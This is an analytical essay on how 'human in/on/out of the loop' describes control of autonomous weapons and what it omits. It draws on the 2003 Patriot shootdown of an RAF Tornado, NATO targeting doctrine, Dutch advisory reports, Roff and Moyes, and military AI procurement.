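# Human control before and around the moment of use: what "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" leave out

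## What the loop positions describe, and what they leave out

Engineers, soldiers and regulators often describe human control over an automated system by saying what a person can do while the system acts. The "loop" is the cycle in which the system senses something, chooses a response and carries it out. A person *in the loop* must approve an action before the system takes it. A person *on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can stop it. A person *out of the loop* (some writers say "off the loop") cannot intervene once the system has started.

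A modern car can put its driver in all three positions. When the car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it, the driver is in the loop. When adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead and the driver can brake at any time, the driver is on the loop. When a crash sensor fires the airbag, the driver is out of the loop, because the airbag inflates before the driver could intervene.

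The standard military definitions follow the same pattern. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them, and those that fire with no human input. One of its examples is the SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010. The robot detects people with heat and motion sensors and alerts a command center, where soldiers decide whether to fire its machine gun, which puts them in the loop. But an engineering journal reported that the SGR-1 also has an automatic mode in which it can make that decision itself. In that mode, a soldier who was watching and could override the robot would be on the loop, and everyone would be out of the loop if nobody was watching. The same robot can therefore fit any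 of the three positions, depending on its mode and whether a soldier is supervising it.

Most of the debate about these positions concerns weapons, and a few of its terms recur throughout. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons with a person on the loop, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out when it compared its categories with those of the US directive on autonomy in weapons. *International humanitarian law* is the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to aim only at military targets, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. Governments discuss how that law applies to autonomous weapons in the *CCW expert group*, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners first asked governments for "meaningful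 human control", meaning control that is real and not merely formal. The expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood (2026) attributes the change to some states finding the older phrase too political. A system's *lifecycle* runs from the decision to build it through design, testing, fielding, use and modification to its retirement. The *moment of use* is the short part of the lifecycle from activation to the end of the action.

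### Where the terms come from and who still uses them

The phrase "in the loop" predates the systems it now describes. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 survey of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, which was enough for the machines of the time.

"On the loop" was a response to the speed of computers. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, which covered unmanned aircraft up to 2047, predicted that people would increasingly move from "in" to "on" the loop and monitor the execution of certain decisions. The loop was the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the fighter pilot John Boyd's model of how combatants make decisions. The plan predicted that by 2047 computers would complete this loop in micro- or nanoseconds. That is too fast for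 a person to approve each decision, so the remaining human role was to supervise.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "in the loop" in civilian AI to three traditions. The person in the loop is there to prevent harm in aviation, to authorize serious actions in the weapons debate, and to give feedback from which the model learns in machine learning. Someone who supervises an AI agent today may be doing all three jobs at once, and the phrase does not distinguish them.

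Organizations still state their policy in these terms. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners, in fields from banking to defense, about how their organizations come to trust generative AI. Nearly all the organizations keep a human in the loop by default, and one retail bank's policy requires this for every AI system. Many respondents expected to move to "on the loop" later. One who works on defense surveillance said that national law forbids that step for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do.

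AI companies use the same terms to set limits on the use of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves and "take humans out of the loop entirely".

### The critique

A loop position tells readers only who may intervene at the moment of use. What the system then does also depends on what its builders enabled it to recognize, the conditions in which testers tried it, where a commander sent it and with what orders, and who has to answer for the result. People settle most of these matters beforehand, and can settle them well for one system and badly for another. Two systems with the same loop position can therefore differ greatly in how much control people have over them.

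Critics of the loop do not always separate the modest version of this argument from the ambitious one. The modest version holds that earlier decisions determine how much the person at the console can accomplish, because they fix the time available, the information on the screen and the habits the person brings. Someone who thinks that control happens only at the moment of use can accept all of that. The ambitious version holds that earlier decisions are themselves control, perhaps enough that nobody needs to be at the console. Wood defends a position of this kind, which is far more contentious because a designer or planner decides without seeing the situation in which the system will act.

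In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as systems become more autonomous, human authority matters more in design, programming and authorization than at the point of action. They warn that spreading authority across designers, commanders and operators makes it harder to say who was responsible for an outcome.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also objects that the loop sets no standard for the quality of human involvement. A person at the switch is in or on the loop whether awake or asleep. His example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but the projectile arrives within moments. Much of this critique was already available in *Losing Humanity*, the report that popularized the three definitions, which quoted the robotics writer Peter W. Singer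 on the same weapon. Singer said the operator had half a second to overrule the machine and placed the human share of the decision "mainly in the initial programming of the robot".

His other complaint is that nobody can say where the loop begins and ends. A driver using adaptive cruise control is on the loop if the process is keeping a distance, but in the loop if the process is driving the car, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. A case from 2026 gives this complaint some support. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a CNN report that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes were in the air before the error was discovered. If the loop is the boarding, humans controlled it from start to finish. The AI was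 used earlier, for an intelligence report (how exactly the analyst used it is not public), so a label attached to the boarding decision would not have covered that use.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. Patriot is a ground-based air defense system that tracks objects by radar and intercepts them with missiles. The crew at the controls had about a minute to decide and could have held their fire.

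The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, describes the sequence of events. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun descending towards its base. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but received no answer. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the crew launched in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

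On that account the crew were in the loop. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and described its operating protocol as "largely automatic", which sounds closer to "on the loop". The label makes little difference here, because under either one, someone present could have prevented the launch.

What went wrong, then? Caplin (2004), the junior defense minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame, and the Board of Inquiry named eight contributory factors. The Defense Science Board, which was also looking at a second friendly aircraft that Patriot had shot down, named three broad shortfalls: in identification, in shared awareness of the airspace, and in how the Patriot system was meant to operate. Neither body arranged its findings by stage of the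 lifecycle. Arranged that way, they look like this:

| Stage | Ministry of Defence | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|
| Design, programming and testing | Very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, drawn from the many types available worldwide | Software, displays and an automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks; an encrypted IFF mode with a record of poor performance in exercises |
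| Doctrine and training | Crews who had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with practice on generic threats and little on false alarms | Operators who had learned to trust the software |
| Rules and instructions | Self-defense rules too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft; misleading instructions for aircrew flying without IFF | No separate finding |
| Deployment and planning | Communications equipment still in transit from the US; missing codes for the unencrypted IFF mode; return routes that took no account of Patriot positions | Poor links between the coalition's air defense systems |
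| Moment of use | A fault in the Tornado's IFF, unknown to its crew | No separate finding |

The bottom row lists a piece of broken equipment in the aircraft. Neither body lists a blunder by the Patriot crew. The closest is the Board of Inquiry's remark that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Board blamed the doctrine, which called for crews to engage early.

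The crew had a minute to check what they were seeing, but other people had closed off or narrowed each way of checking before the Tornado appeared on the screen. The display showed a missile because the programmed criteria were loose enough for a descending Tornado to fit them. The crew could also query the aircraft's IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. That left only the encrypted mode, in which the Tornado did not respond. (A power failure had probably disabled the aircraft's IFF, so the missing codes may have made no difference; the Board claimed only that their absence raised the probability of the accident.) Battalion headquarters could have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace, but they could reach it only by radio relay through a neighboring battery.

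A second battery with the same number of people at the same controls, and the same minute to decide, would have the same loop position as the first. But if its computer held criteria that fit the missiles Iraq was known to have, its communications equipment had arrived, and its crew had practiced on false alarms, then by the Board's findings it would have been less likely to fire at the Tornado. Each of these differences comes from a decision that someone made before the moment of use. Nobody can say how much less likely the second battery would have been to fire, because the Board did not rank its eight factors, the full American report is classified, and the Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too limited to determine exact causes.

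The Defense Science Board's figures also show why a person at the console was a weak safeguard in this setting. Over thirty days Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 fire units deployed, Patriot radars may together have had friendly aircraft in view millions of times. Even an error rate of one in a million would then produce several false alarms, each displayed to a crew as an incoming missile. Patriot's designers had prepared for the reverse, a sky full of missiles in which hesitation could be deadly. The system did well against missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The same software with the same loop position might have served well in a different war, and using it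 under a sky full of friendly aircraft was a deployment decision.

The case establishes the modest version of the critique about as firmly as one accident can, because it shows that earlier decisions shaped the outcome. It gives less support to the ambitious version, because it does not show that the people who made those decisions controlled the outcome. Nobody who wrote the missile criteria or shipped the communications equipment late intended or foresaw the deaths of two British airmen.

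### What the vocabulary is good for

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement in and control over what a Patriot battery does. Its members clearly thought it mattered who could stop the system, and how easily. They added that this would take new software, displays and training, so even a remedy at the console depended on work done away from it.

They had reason to care about the console. The Patriot crew did have a chance to save the Tornado, though their training had made it slim, since a short wait would probably have been enough. If the battery had fired by itself on the same criteria, nobody could have chosen to wait. The loop positions express this real difference, between a system that someone can stop and one that nobody can, in three or four words. A company can put those words in a contract, and a bank can put them in a policy that every employee understands.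 But terms this short leave out detail. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* said of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that, without the full contract, it was hard to say what humans would be "in the loop" *for*.

The people who spread these terms did not offer them as a complete theory of control either. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to matter. That is a judgment about the quality of supervision, which the three positions do not describe. The U.S. Air Force moved people from "in" to "on" the loop, and on the same page wrote that commanders must be able to adjust a system's autonomy by type and phase of mission, just as they set rules of engagement for their troops. The critique therefore applies less to the terms than to the later habit of giving a loop position as the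 answer when someone asks whether a system is under human control.

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop evaluating AI by loop position, though he grants that the idea may still suit single, isolated decisions. A less drastic option is to widen the definition of the loop to include earlier decisions. James Baker does this in *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020), which DiNapoli cites, arguing that a human is always in the loop because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. This is true in a sense, but it gives an airbag the same label as a sentry robot that waits for a soldier's command, so the label no longer distinguishes machines that someone can stop from those that nobody can. It seems better to keep "loop" for the moment of use and find other names for the control people exercise before and around it.

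## Accounts that spread human control over a system's whole life

### Two loops instead of one

The AIV and the CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law respectively, avoided this problem in their 2015 joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by describing two loops instead of one. In the "narrow loop", the weapon selects and engages a target by itself after activation. The "wider loop" is the whole *targeting process*, the military procedure that leads from a commander's objectives to an attack and its assessment. In the wider loop, people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, plan the attack and consider what it may do to civilians.

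People can be outside a weapon's narrow loop but still in the wider one. The councils' example is the Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that flies a search pattern over a chosen area and attacks enemy radars that match its programmed criteria. The operators know what type of target it will attack, where, and during what period, but not which radar it will hit, and they cannot halt an attack once they have activated the weapon. Even so, people chose radars as the target type and set the area and time limit. AIV/CAVV even denied that such a weapon decides anything, since it only follows human rules in response to what its sensors detect.

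On this view, the decision to use force moves earlier. A rifleman decides just before he fires at a particular person, whereas the definitive decision with a Harpy comes when a commander chooses to deploy and activate it. The decision to attack any one radar is implicit in that choice. The commander cannot check each target by looking, as a rifleman can, and therefore has to know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors, whether its criteria leave room for false targets, and whether civilians are in the area. The councils warned that a weapon that finds vehicles by their heat and shape might attack a school bus. Accountability also moves to the commander who deploys the weapon and the soldier who activates it.

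In 2015 AIV/CAVV thought that earlier control of this kind could be enough on three conditions, which they took from the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. People must make an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon for realistic conditions, and its users must be properly trained. In this account, design and testing are preconditions for a good decision by the commander, and the loop itself begins with targeting.

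The councils also said that people would lose control if they could no longer predict what the weapon would do, for instance because it rewrote its own rules from experience. They would also lose control if machines ran the entire targeting process, from setting the objective to choosing the time and place of the attack. People would then be "beyond the wider loop", though the councils could not see why a state would want such a weapon.

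The Dutch government took up the wider loop in its response. GroenLinks, the Dutch green party, said the government should insist on control at least "on the loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) listed the Dutch approach among the "overly permissive" definitions of meaningful human control.

### The point of no return

The councils cited Mark Roorda's work for their description of targeting. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, starts from the common objection to autonomous weapons that no machine can tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. He replies that no rule of international humanitarian law requires a weapon to do either. The law regulates results. An attack can be lawful because the weapon discriminates well, or because somebody used a crude weapon in a place where it could hit only lawful targets. A weapon only has to suit the situation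 in which a person decides to use it.

This puts great weight on one decision. Roorda defines it as the last point at which people can still influence the direct violent effects, and he shows that this point does not always coincide with the firing of a munition:

- A sniper reaches it by pulling the trigger.
- With a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible.
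- With a platform programmed to find and attack enemy tanks in a certain area, it comes when somebody launches the platform, before it has fired at anything and perhaps before there is a tank in the area at all.

Whoever lets events pass that point has to judge whether the effects will be lawful and in line with orders. Roorda lists what this person needs to know: the present situation, how the weapon will function, how the situation may change before the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If not convinced, this person must postpone the attack, plan further or call it off. Planners can make the judgment easier by narrowing the targets, the area or the time.

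So Roorda too considers earlier control sufficient, provided that the last person to decide has good grounds for expecting lawful effects. He concludes that such weapons may be lawful in many situations if a state follows steps like NATO's, and he thinks existing law makes "meaningful human control" redundant. He also points out that, paradoxically, commanders may restrict a weapon's use more as it becomes more sophisticated, because they may understand less well how it will respond.

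In Roorda's account, all of NATO's planning thus leads to one informed person at the point of no return. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal researcher, set out to learn how much such a person actually knows and decides.

### What people decide in each phase of targeting

For her research Ekelhof attended targeting courses, wargames and exercises, and talked to more than fifty military practitioners. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, uses what they told her to explain NATO's doctrine, which divides targeting into six phases. (In practice the phases overlap, and staff often go back to earlier ones.)

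Before the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body in which all members sit, decides whether to intervene. It sets the political aims, imposes limits and approves broad *target sets*, such as air defenses or military supplies. Its guidance is often vague, which leaves much for others to decide.

In phase 1, which sets the objectives, the joint force commander, who is responsible for the whole campaign, turns the political aims into military objectives. The joint force commander and the commanders of the land, sea, air and special forces then turn these into concrete tasks. This phase also introduces restrictions on collateral damage. In principle, staff can later trace every target back to one of these objectives.

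**Phase 2 (targets)** is among the longest phases. Analysts first study an enemy system as a whole to find where an attack would have the desired effect. This can take months and needs unusual expertise. For example, bombing the wrong part of an oil refinery could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently ruins the refinery, so targeteers need someone who knows refineries. Other staff then check that the intelligence is still correct, and that each target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how a unit may use force). They also ask what would happen if nobody attacked the target. Finally, a board with legal and political advisers and national representatives discusses the candidates, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one. The approved targets go on a prioritized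 list.

In **phase 3 (weapons)**, specialists work out which means, and how many, would achieve the desired effect on each target. The means need not be lethal. Other staff estimate the collateral damage, and the commander uses their estimate to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

In **phase 4 (assignment)**, the joint force commander gives final approval, matches means to targets and assigns each target to one of the forces, along with any restrictions added in earlier phases.

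In **phase 5, the mission**, planners in the assigned force go through the same questions again in more detail, including the precautions that the law requires. A crew then carries out the attack, which is the first time in the process that anyone uses a weapon.

In **phase 6, assessment**, staff examine whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and they use the results to help set new objectives. A crater is easy to see, but it is much harder to establish whether destroying an airfield has weakened a regime's standing with its people, and damage to civilians may not be visible from the air.

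Debates about autonomous weapons concentrate on phase 5, when a weapon "selects and engages" a target. But in NATO's process, people have usually selected the target in phase 2, before anyone has chosen a weapon. Ekelhof concludes that governments should pay attention to the software that helps with that earlier selection. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. That is one person's estimate, but it fits the direction of US investment in Project Maven, a Defense Department program that set out to automate the analysis of drone video.

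Software of this kind can affect who ends up on the target list, even though it doesn't fire weapons. It can show an analyst only some of the data, or attach a label such as "weapon" or "hostile intent" to what a camera has recorded. The mistake about the Chinese ship in 2026 arose at a similarly early stage.

### A planned air strike

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof follows a routine mission step by step to examine what remains for the person who releases the weapon. A pilot has to bomb a military compound from an F-16, a crewed fighter aircraft, at night in heavy rain and thick cloud. The bombs are JDAMs, which steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation.

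Before take-off, the pilot receives a package prepared by others. It contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact point the bombs should hit, the recommended type and number of weapons, the weather forecast, and an estimate of collateral damage. The estimate is low, provided the pilot follows the planners' precautions.

The flight then follows a cycle that air forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Each step seems to involve a judgment, but someone else has already made almost all of them for this pilot.

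To *find* the target, the pilot navigates to the area from which the bombs can reach the programmed coordinates. *Fixing* it means confirming that it is the right target. The pilot typically can't see the compound through the cloud, and relies on the aircraft's instruments and on the staff who validated the target. *Tracking* a building takes no effort. In the *target* step, the pilot only has to load the coordinates, because intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander considered the law, collateral damage and the risk to friendly troops before take-off. As the risk of collateral damage is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking tactical command again.

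To *engage*, the pilot waits until the computer suggests the best moment and then presses the release switch, which aircrews call "pickling". The bombs then fall without the pilot guiding them. The pilot's final *assessment* may be little more than a report that they hit something, and others will have to gather the rest of the evidence later. Throughout this cycle, the pilot neither collects intelligence about the target nor analyzes whether the attack is lawful.

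This pilot is in the loop by any ordinary definition, because no bomb falls until a person presses the switch. Whether the pilot has meaningful human control is harder to say, and Ekelhof presents a case for each answer. The campaign group Article 36 holds that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not control in any substantive sense. But the pilot knows what the target is and what the bombs will do to it, and may have enough information to act lawfully. Ekelhof suspects that this is the wrong question, and that it would be better to ask how the armed forces as an organization make sure that people control the critical decisions. She calls her answer *distributed control*, in which many individuals, and sometimes machines, shape the attack at different points, and the decision is not made at any single moment.

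Ekelhof and Roorda describe the same NATO process but differ on its last step. For Roorda, the last decision in a long chain is the decisive one. In Ekelhof's strike, the last person in the chain is the pilot, who could in principle still refuse to press the switch but has to take on trust most of what Roorda thinks the last decision-maker should know.

### How far the example carries

Ekelhof's example mission, which she based on interviews, is a planned attack on a fixed target that bad weather hides from the pilot. When a target appears unexpectedly, the pilot's role in keeping the attack lawful may be very different. The pilot is not necessarily better informed, since crews on such missions sometimes receive so little information that they do not know what type of target they are attacking. According to Ekelhof, several people still share control in these cases, whatever each of them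 contributes.

Ekelhof's account of targeting doesn't cover self-defense. There is no time to run a six-phase process while a missile is approaching, so she excludes defensive systems, including Patriot. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was such a system, so no board of lawyers and analysts had reviewed that launch. Most of the earlier decisions that mattered in that case also fall outside an account of targeting.

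The F-16 strike also differs from attacks by the weapons at issue in the wider debate, because its planners knew which compound the bombs would hit. People who launch a Harpy know only that its target will be a radar somewhere in the area. Roorda notes that NATO planners work with both individual targets, on which they have gathered enough data, and categories of target whose members they have yet to find. When control over an individual target is distributed, several people have examined that target. With a category, they have examined only a description, and something that matches it may turn up later, next to people whom nobody considered. The F-16 case makes it plausible that humans can have a good deal of control even when the pilot's role is small, but it does not establish this for a weapon that picks its own targets from a category.

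Some evidence from outside the interviews also supports looking at the whole process. Ekelhof cites research that used operational data from American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan and found that reducing civilian casualties depended on planning and training as well as on the aircraft. But militaries can also run the process badly. NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the 1990s, in Libya in 2011, and at the start of the campaign against the Islamic State. The US Air Force warns in its own doctrine that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can lose sight of the objectives and slide into "blind target servicing". Spreading decisions over many people creates more chances both to catch mistakes and to make them, and each decision limits what the next person can do about a mistake.

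Ekelhof does not say how much distributed control is enough. In a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. In her blog post, she allows that the concept can serve as a threshold for acceptable conduct if those who apply it recognize that control is distributed.

### Someone must still judge each attack

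Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed a threshold of that kind before Ekelhof wrote. In a paper for diplomats at the UN talks, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, placed control in three layers:

- Before a conflict, it lies in design, development, acquisition and training.
- During the conflict, a commander applies the weapon to a particular place and time, and weighs what it should achieve against the risk of unwanted effects.
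- Afterwards, institutions hold people accountable, and the prospect of this also influences how they behave in the earlier layers.

The layers depend on one another. A commander cannot predict what a weapon will do if its designers made it unpredictable, or if nobody passed on guidance about where it works. Roff and Moyes thought it unreasonable to expect designers to build in human control unless someone outside demanded it. They cited the scientists who halted recombinant DNA research in the 1970s as proof that researchers can restrain their own work, but in 2016 there was no agreement on what kind of human control weapons engineers should build in.

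Up to this point the account resembles the wider loop, but it differs in its rule about the middle layer. Military planners distinguish the strategic level, where leaders set the aims of a war, the operational level, where commanders plan campaigns, and the tactical level, where units fight. Roff and Moyes hold that humans must exercise control at the tactical level, over each individual attack. Orders given at a higher level do not meet this requirement, and earlier control is necessary but not sufficient. A weapon may move on from one attack to the next only if a person orders it to and makes a new legal judgment.

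They derive this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". As they read it, the drafters expected people to use their judgment attack by attack. They also fear that many strikes could otherwise be treated as one attack. Suppose a weapon could patrol a province for a week and destroy any tank it found. Its owners might call the whole week one attack and make one legal judgment on the first morning. The law's wording would not change, but the person making that judgment would know almost nothing about the circumstances of each strike.

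Roorda would allow the week-long patrol only if the person who launched the weapon could foresee that all its effects would be lawful. In a province with civilians, that person almost certainly could not, so Roorda would join Roff and Moyes in rejecting the patrol. Over an empty stretch of desert, the person might be able to. Roorda would then let the weapon attack one tank after another, while Roff and Moyes would still require an order for each attack.

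One weakness of their rule, which they admit, is that the law does not define in practical terms what one "attack" is. The rule's strictness depends on that definition. An attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and it is partly an open question how far apart these may be or how long the whole attack may last.

In the F-16 strike, staff validated the compound at the operational level, which this account does not count as control over the attack. The pilot acted at the tactical level but made no legal judgment. The strike meets the account's standard only if the planners in the assigned force, who reconsider the legal questions in phase 5, are the ones exercising control. Presumably they are, but then even Roff and Moyes's tactical control can lie with people who are on the ground when the bombs fall.

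Roff later stressed, in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that their idea had never required physical control over the weapon. In this broad sense, human control is the set of structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

### Moving control forward, into procurement and design

The Dutch councils moved towards a fuller account of the lifecycle in their later report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (AIV/CAVV, 2022). In this report, control starts with design and procurement, and no single person should ever hold all of it. The more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the decision-making process control should begin. Developers write and test the code and shape what operators will see. The state that buys the weapon tests it and carries out a *legal review*, a check on whether its use would break international law. Politicians can limit its use, for example to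 the open sea or to defense. The councils also wanted the Dutch government to discuss any autonomous weapons involved when it writes to parliament about a military deployment.

AIV/CAVV still proposed, as one of their criteria for regulation, that operators should be able to monitor a weapon remotely and intervene, especially where it may kill. The councils left open whether a veto is enough or whether someone should have to approve each target. They also called for a ban on weapons that learn their own rules and attack "without the possibility of human intervention". It is unclear whether the ban would cover the Harpy, which the councils had described in 2015 without calling for a ban, because its criteria are fixed but nobody can stop its attack.

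Britain and Australia presented accounts of this type to the CCW expert group. In a 2018 paper, Britain looked for "touchpoints" between humans and machines in both weapons development and targeting. In a 2019 paper, Australia described a "system of control" across development and use.

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen's 2024 doctoral thesis from Delft, combines three layers with three periods (before, during and after deployment). The layers are technical (the machine), socio-technical (people working with the machine) and governance (the institutions around them). Verdiesen places the control mechanisms of the Dutch armed forces, including the targeting process, in the resulting grid. Unlike a simple timeline, the grid separates controls that belong to the same period but different layers. For example, an army may test its software thoroughly before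 deployment but have nobody outside the chain of command who can question the results.

Bode, Nadibaidze, Watts and Zhang (2025) also follow the lifecycle, but they write about human *agency*. The AutoPractices toolkit of 2026 belongs to the same line of work. A policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, gives a reason to prefer the term "agency". It argues that when people work with AI, agency is distributed between them and the system and emerges from their interaction, so studying the humans and the machines separately will miss it. If that is right, no list of who decides what in each phase can be complete. For example, when an analyst approves a target after software has sorted the evidence, the analyst's decision depends on what the software displayed.

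### Describing control and demanding it

| Account | Stages | Who acts | Is earlier control enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIV/CAVV in 2015 | Targeting, with design, testing and training as preconditions | Commanders, planners, operators | Yes, if the decision is informed and the weapon predictable |
| Roorda | Targeting, up to the point of no return | Commanders and staff, then one last decision-maker | Yes, if that person has good grounds to expect lawful effects |
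| Ekelhof | Political guidance and six phases of targeting | Politicians, commanders, analysts, lawyers, crews | Sets no threshold |
| Roff and Moyes | Before, during and after conflict | Designers, buyers, tactical commanders, institutions that hold them to account | No, someone must also judge each attack |
| AIV/CAVV in 2022 | Design, procurement, deployment | Developers, buyers, politicians, commanders, operators | No, operators should also be able to intervene |

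The last column suggests that the accounts disagree about how much control is enough, and this reflects a disagreement about what kind of claim to make. The 2015 report, Roorda and Ekelhof mainly describe how armed forces already exercise control. Roff and Moyes, and the Dutch councils in 2022, demand that states build it in. The Modern War Institute essay *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* also makes a demand. It uses a hypothetical strike, in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants, to examine what control the designers had, and what control the planner who authorized the weapon for that environment had, because earlier stages offer opportunities for control that militaries might otherwise miss.

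The descriptive accounts are detailed but not independent of one another. Ekelhof observed the meetings of the committee that wrote the 2015 report. The committee cited Roorda, Roorda thanked Ekelhof for her comments, and two Dutch ministries commissioned her research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. The accounts also describe NATO, and mostly its doctrine. Roorda's conclusion holds for states that follow similar steps, and Ekelhof expects that in a major war states may drop the limits they have set themselves.

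Describing how people control weapons now also doesn't settle how much control they should have. Roff and Moyes ask how far current practice should set expectations for the future, given that human control over existing weapons already has limits. Someone who learns how little the F-16 pilot decides could conclude that pilots never mattered as much as people thought and that a weapon without one loses little, or that the pilot should decide more.

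The choice has legal consequences. If control already exists in the targeting process, states mainly need to follow their own procedures. In 2015 AIV/CAVV saw no need for new law on meaningful human control. By 2022 they wanted a new protocol banning fully autonomous weapons, and international rules for developing, buying and using the rest. Their stated reason was that states and other groups had greatly expanded their work on such weapons since 2015.

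## Requirements, training data and testing

The Dutch councils wanted control over autonomous weapons to begin in design and procurement, before anyone has a particular target in mind. People at these stages can still decide what happens to a target, because they set rules that a system later applies to cases they never see. For example, whoever wrote the Patriot criteria for an anti-radiation missile also unintentionally determined how the battery's computer would classify a Tornado descending towards its base.

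In machine learning, developers collect examples, label them and adjust a model until its answers match the labels, rather than writing the rule themselves. The resulting rule is encoded in millions of numbers, and even the developers cannot simply read it from them. But the developers and their customers chose the task, the examples, the labels and the tests.

Suppose an army wants software that searches drone images for mobile rocket launchers and flags the likely ones. A reviewer examines each flag, and no attack goes ahead without the reviewer's approval. The reviewer is in the loop, however well or badly other people did the earlier work.

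### What the buyer asks for

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical military purchase into six phases (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026). The armed forces assess what they need, specify the technical requirements, invite bids, choose a supplier, manage the contract and delivery, and review the result. For AI, these phases often overlap or repeat. In the second phase, the buyer has to turn what it wants into requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable".

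The army in the example first has to define the task. "Find rocket launchers" leaves open whether to flag a burned-out launcher, a decoy, or a truck with the same chassis and no rockets. If the army does not settle this in the requirements, the people who label the training images will decide, and they may be contractors who have never heard the army discuss it.

The army also has to say which error is worse. A missed launcher may fire on its troops. The driver of a wrongly flagged truck may be killed if the reviewer misses the mistake. A contract that requires only "95 percent accuracy" does not distinguish between these errors, and even useless software may satisfy it. If 20 of every 10,000 objects are launchers, a program that never flags anything is 99.8 percent accurate.

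Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. They argue that during procurement, buyers and suppliers often make design decisions that affect later use. These include how far users can interpret the system's output, how they can oversee the system, and how much testing it gets. SIPRI took this argument to the CCW expert group in March 2026. Its event notice, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), described procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact.

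Features that nobody asks for at this stage can be hard to add later. The contract then specifies what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. Goussac and Boulanin also insist that buyers must be able to check a supplier's claims, with their own experts or through an outside evaluator they trust. Britain took a step toward this in November 2025 with a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which tests models against the defense ministry's own benchmarks.

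Buyers in a hurry may specify less. Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace lets military units buy directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products. A unit at the front knows its own needs well, but by the time it sees a product, the supplier has already chosen the task, the data and the settings. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, though few details of it are public. Where armies and suppliers work closely together, Goussac and Boulanin see a related risk that industry ends up shaping the requirements.

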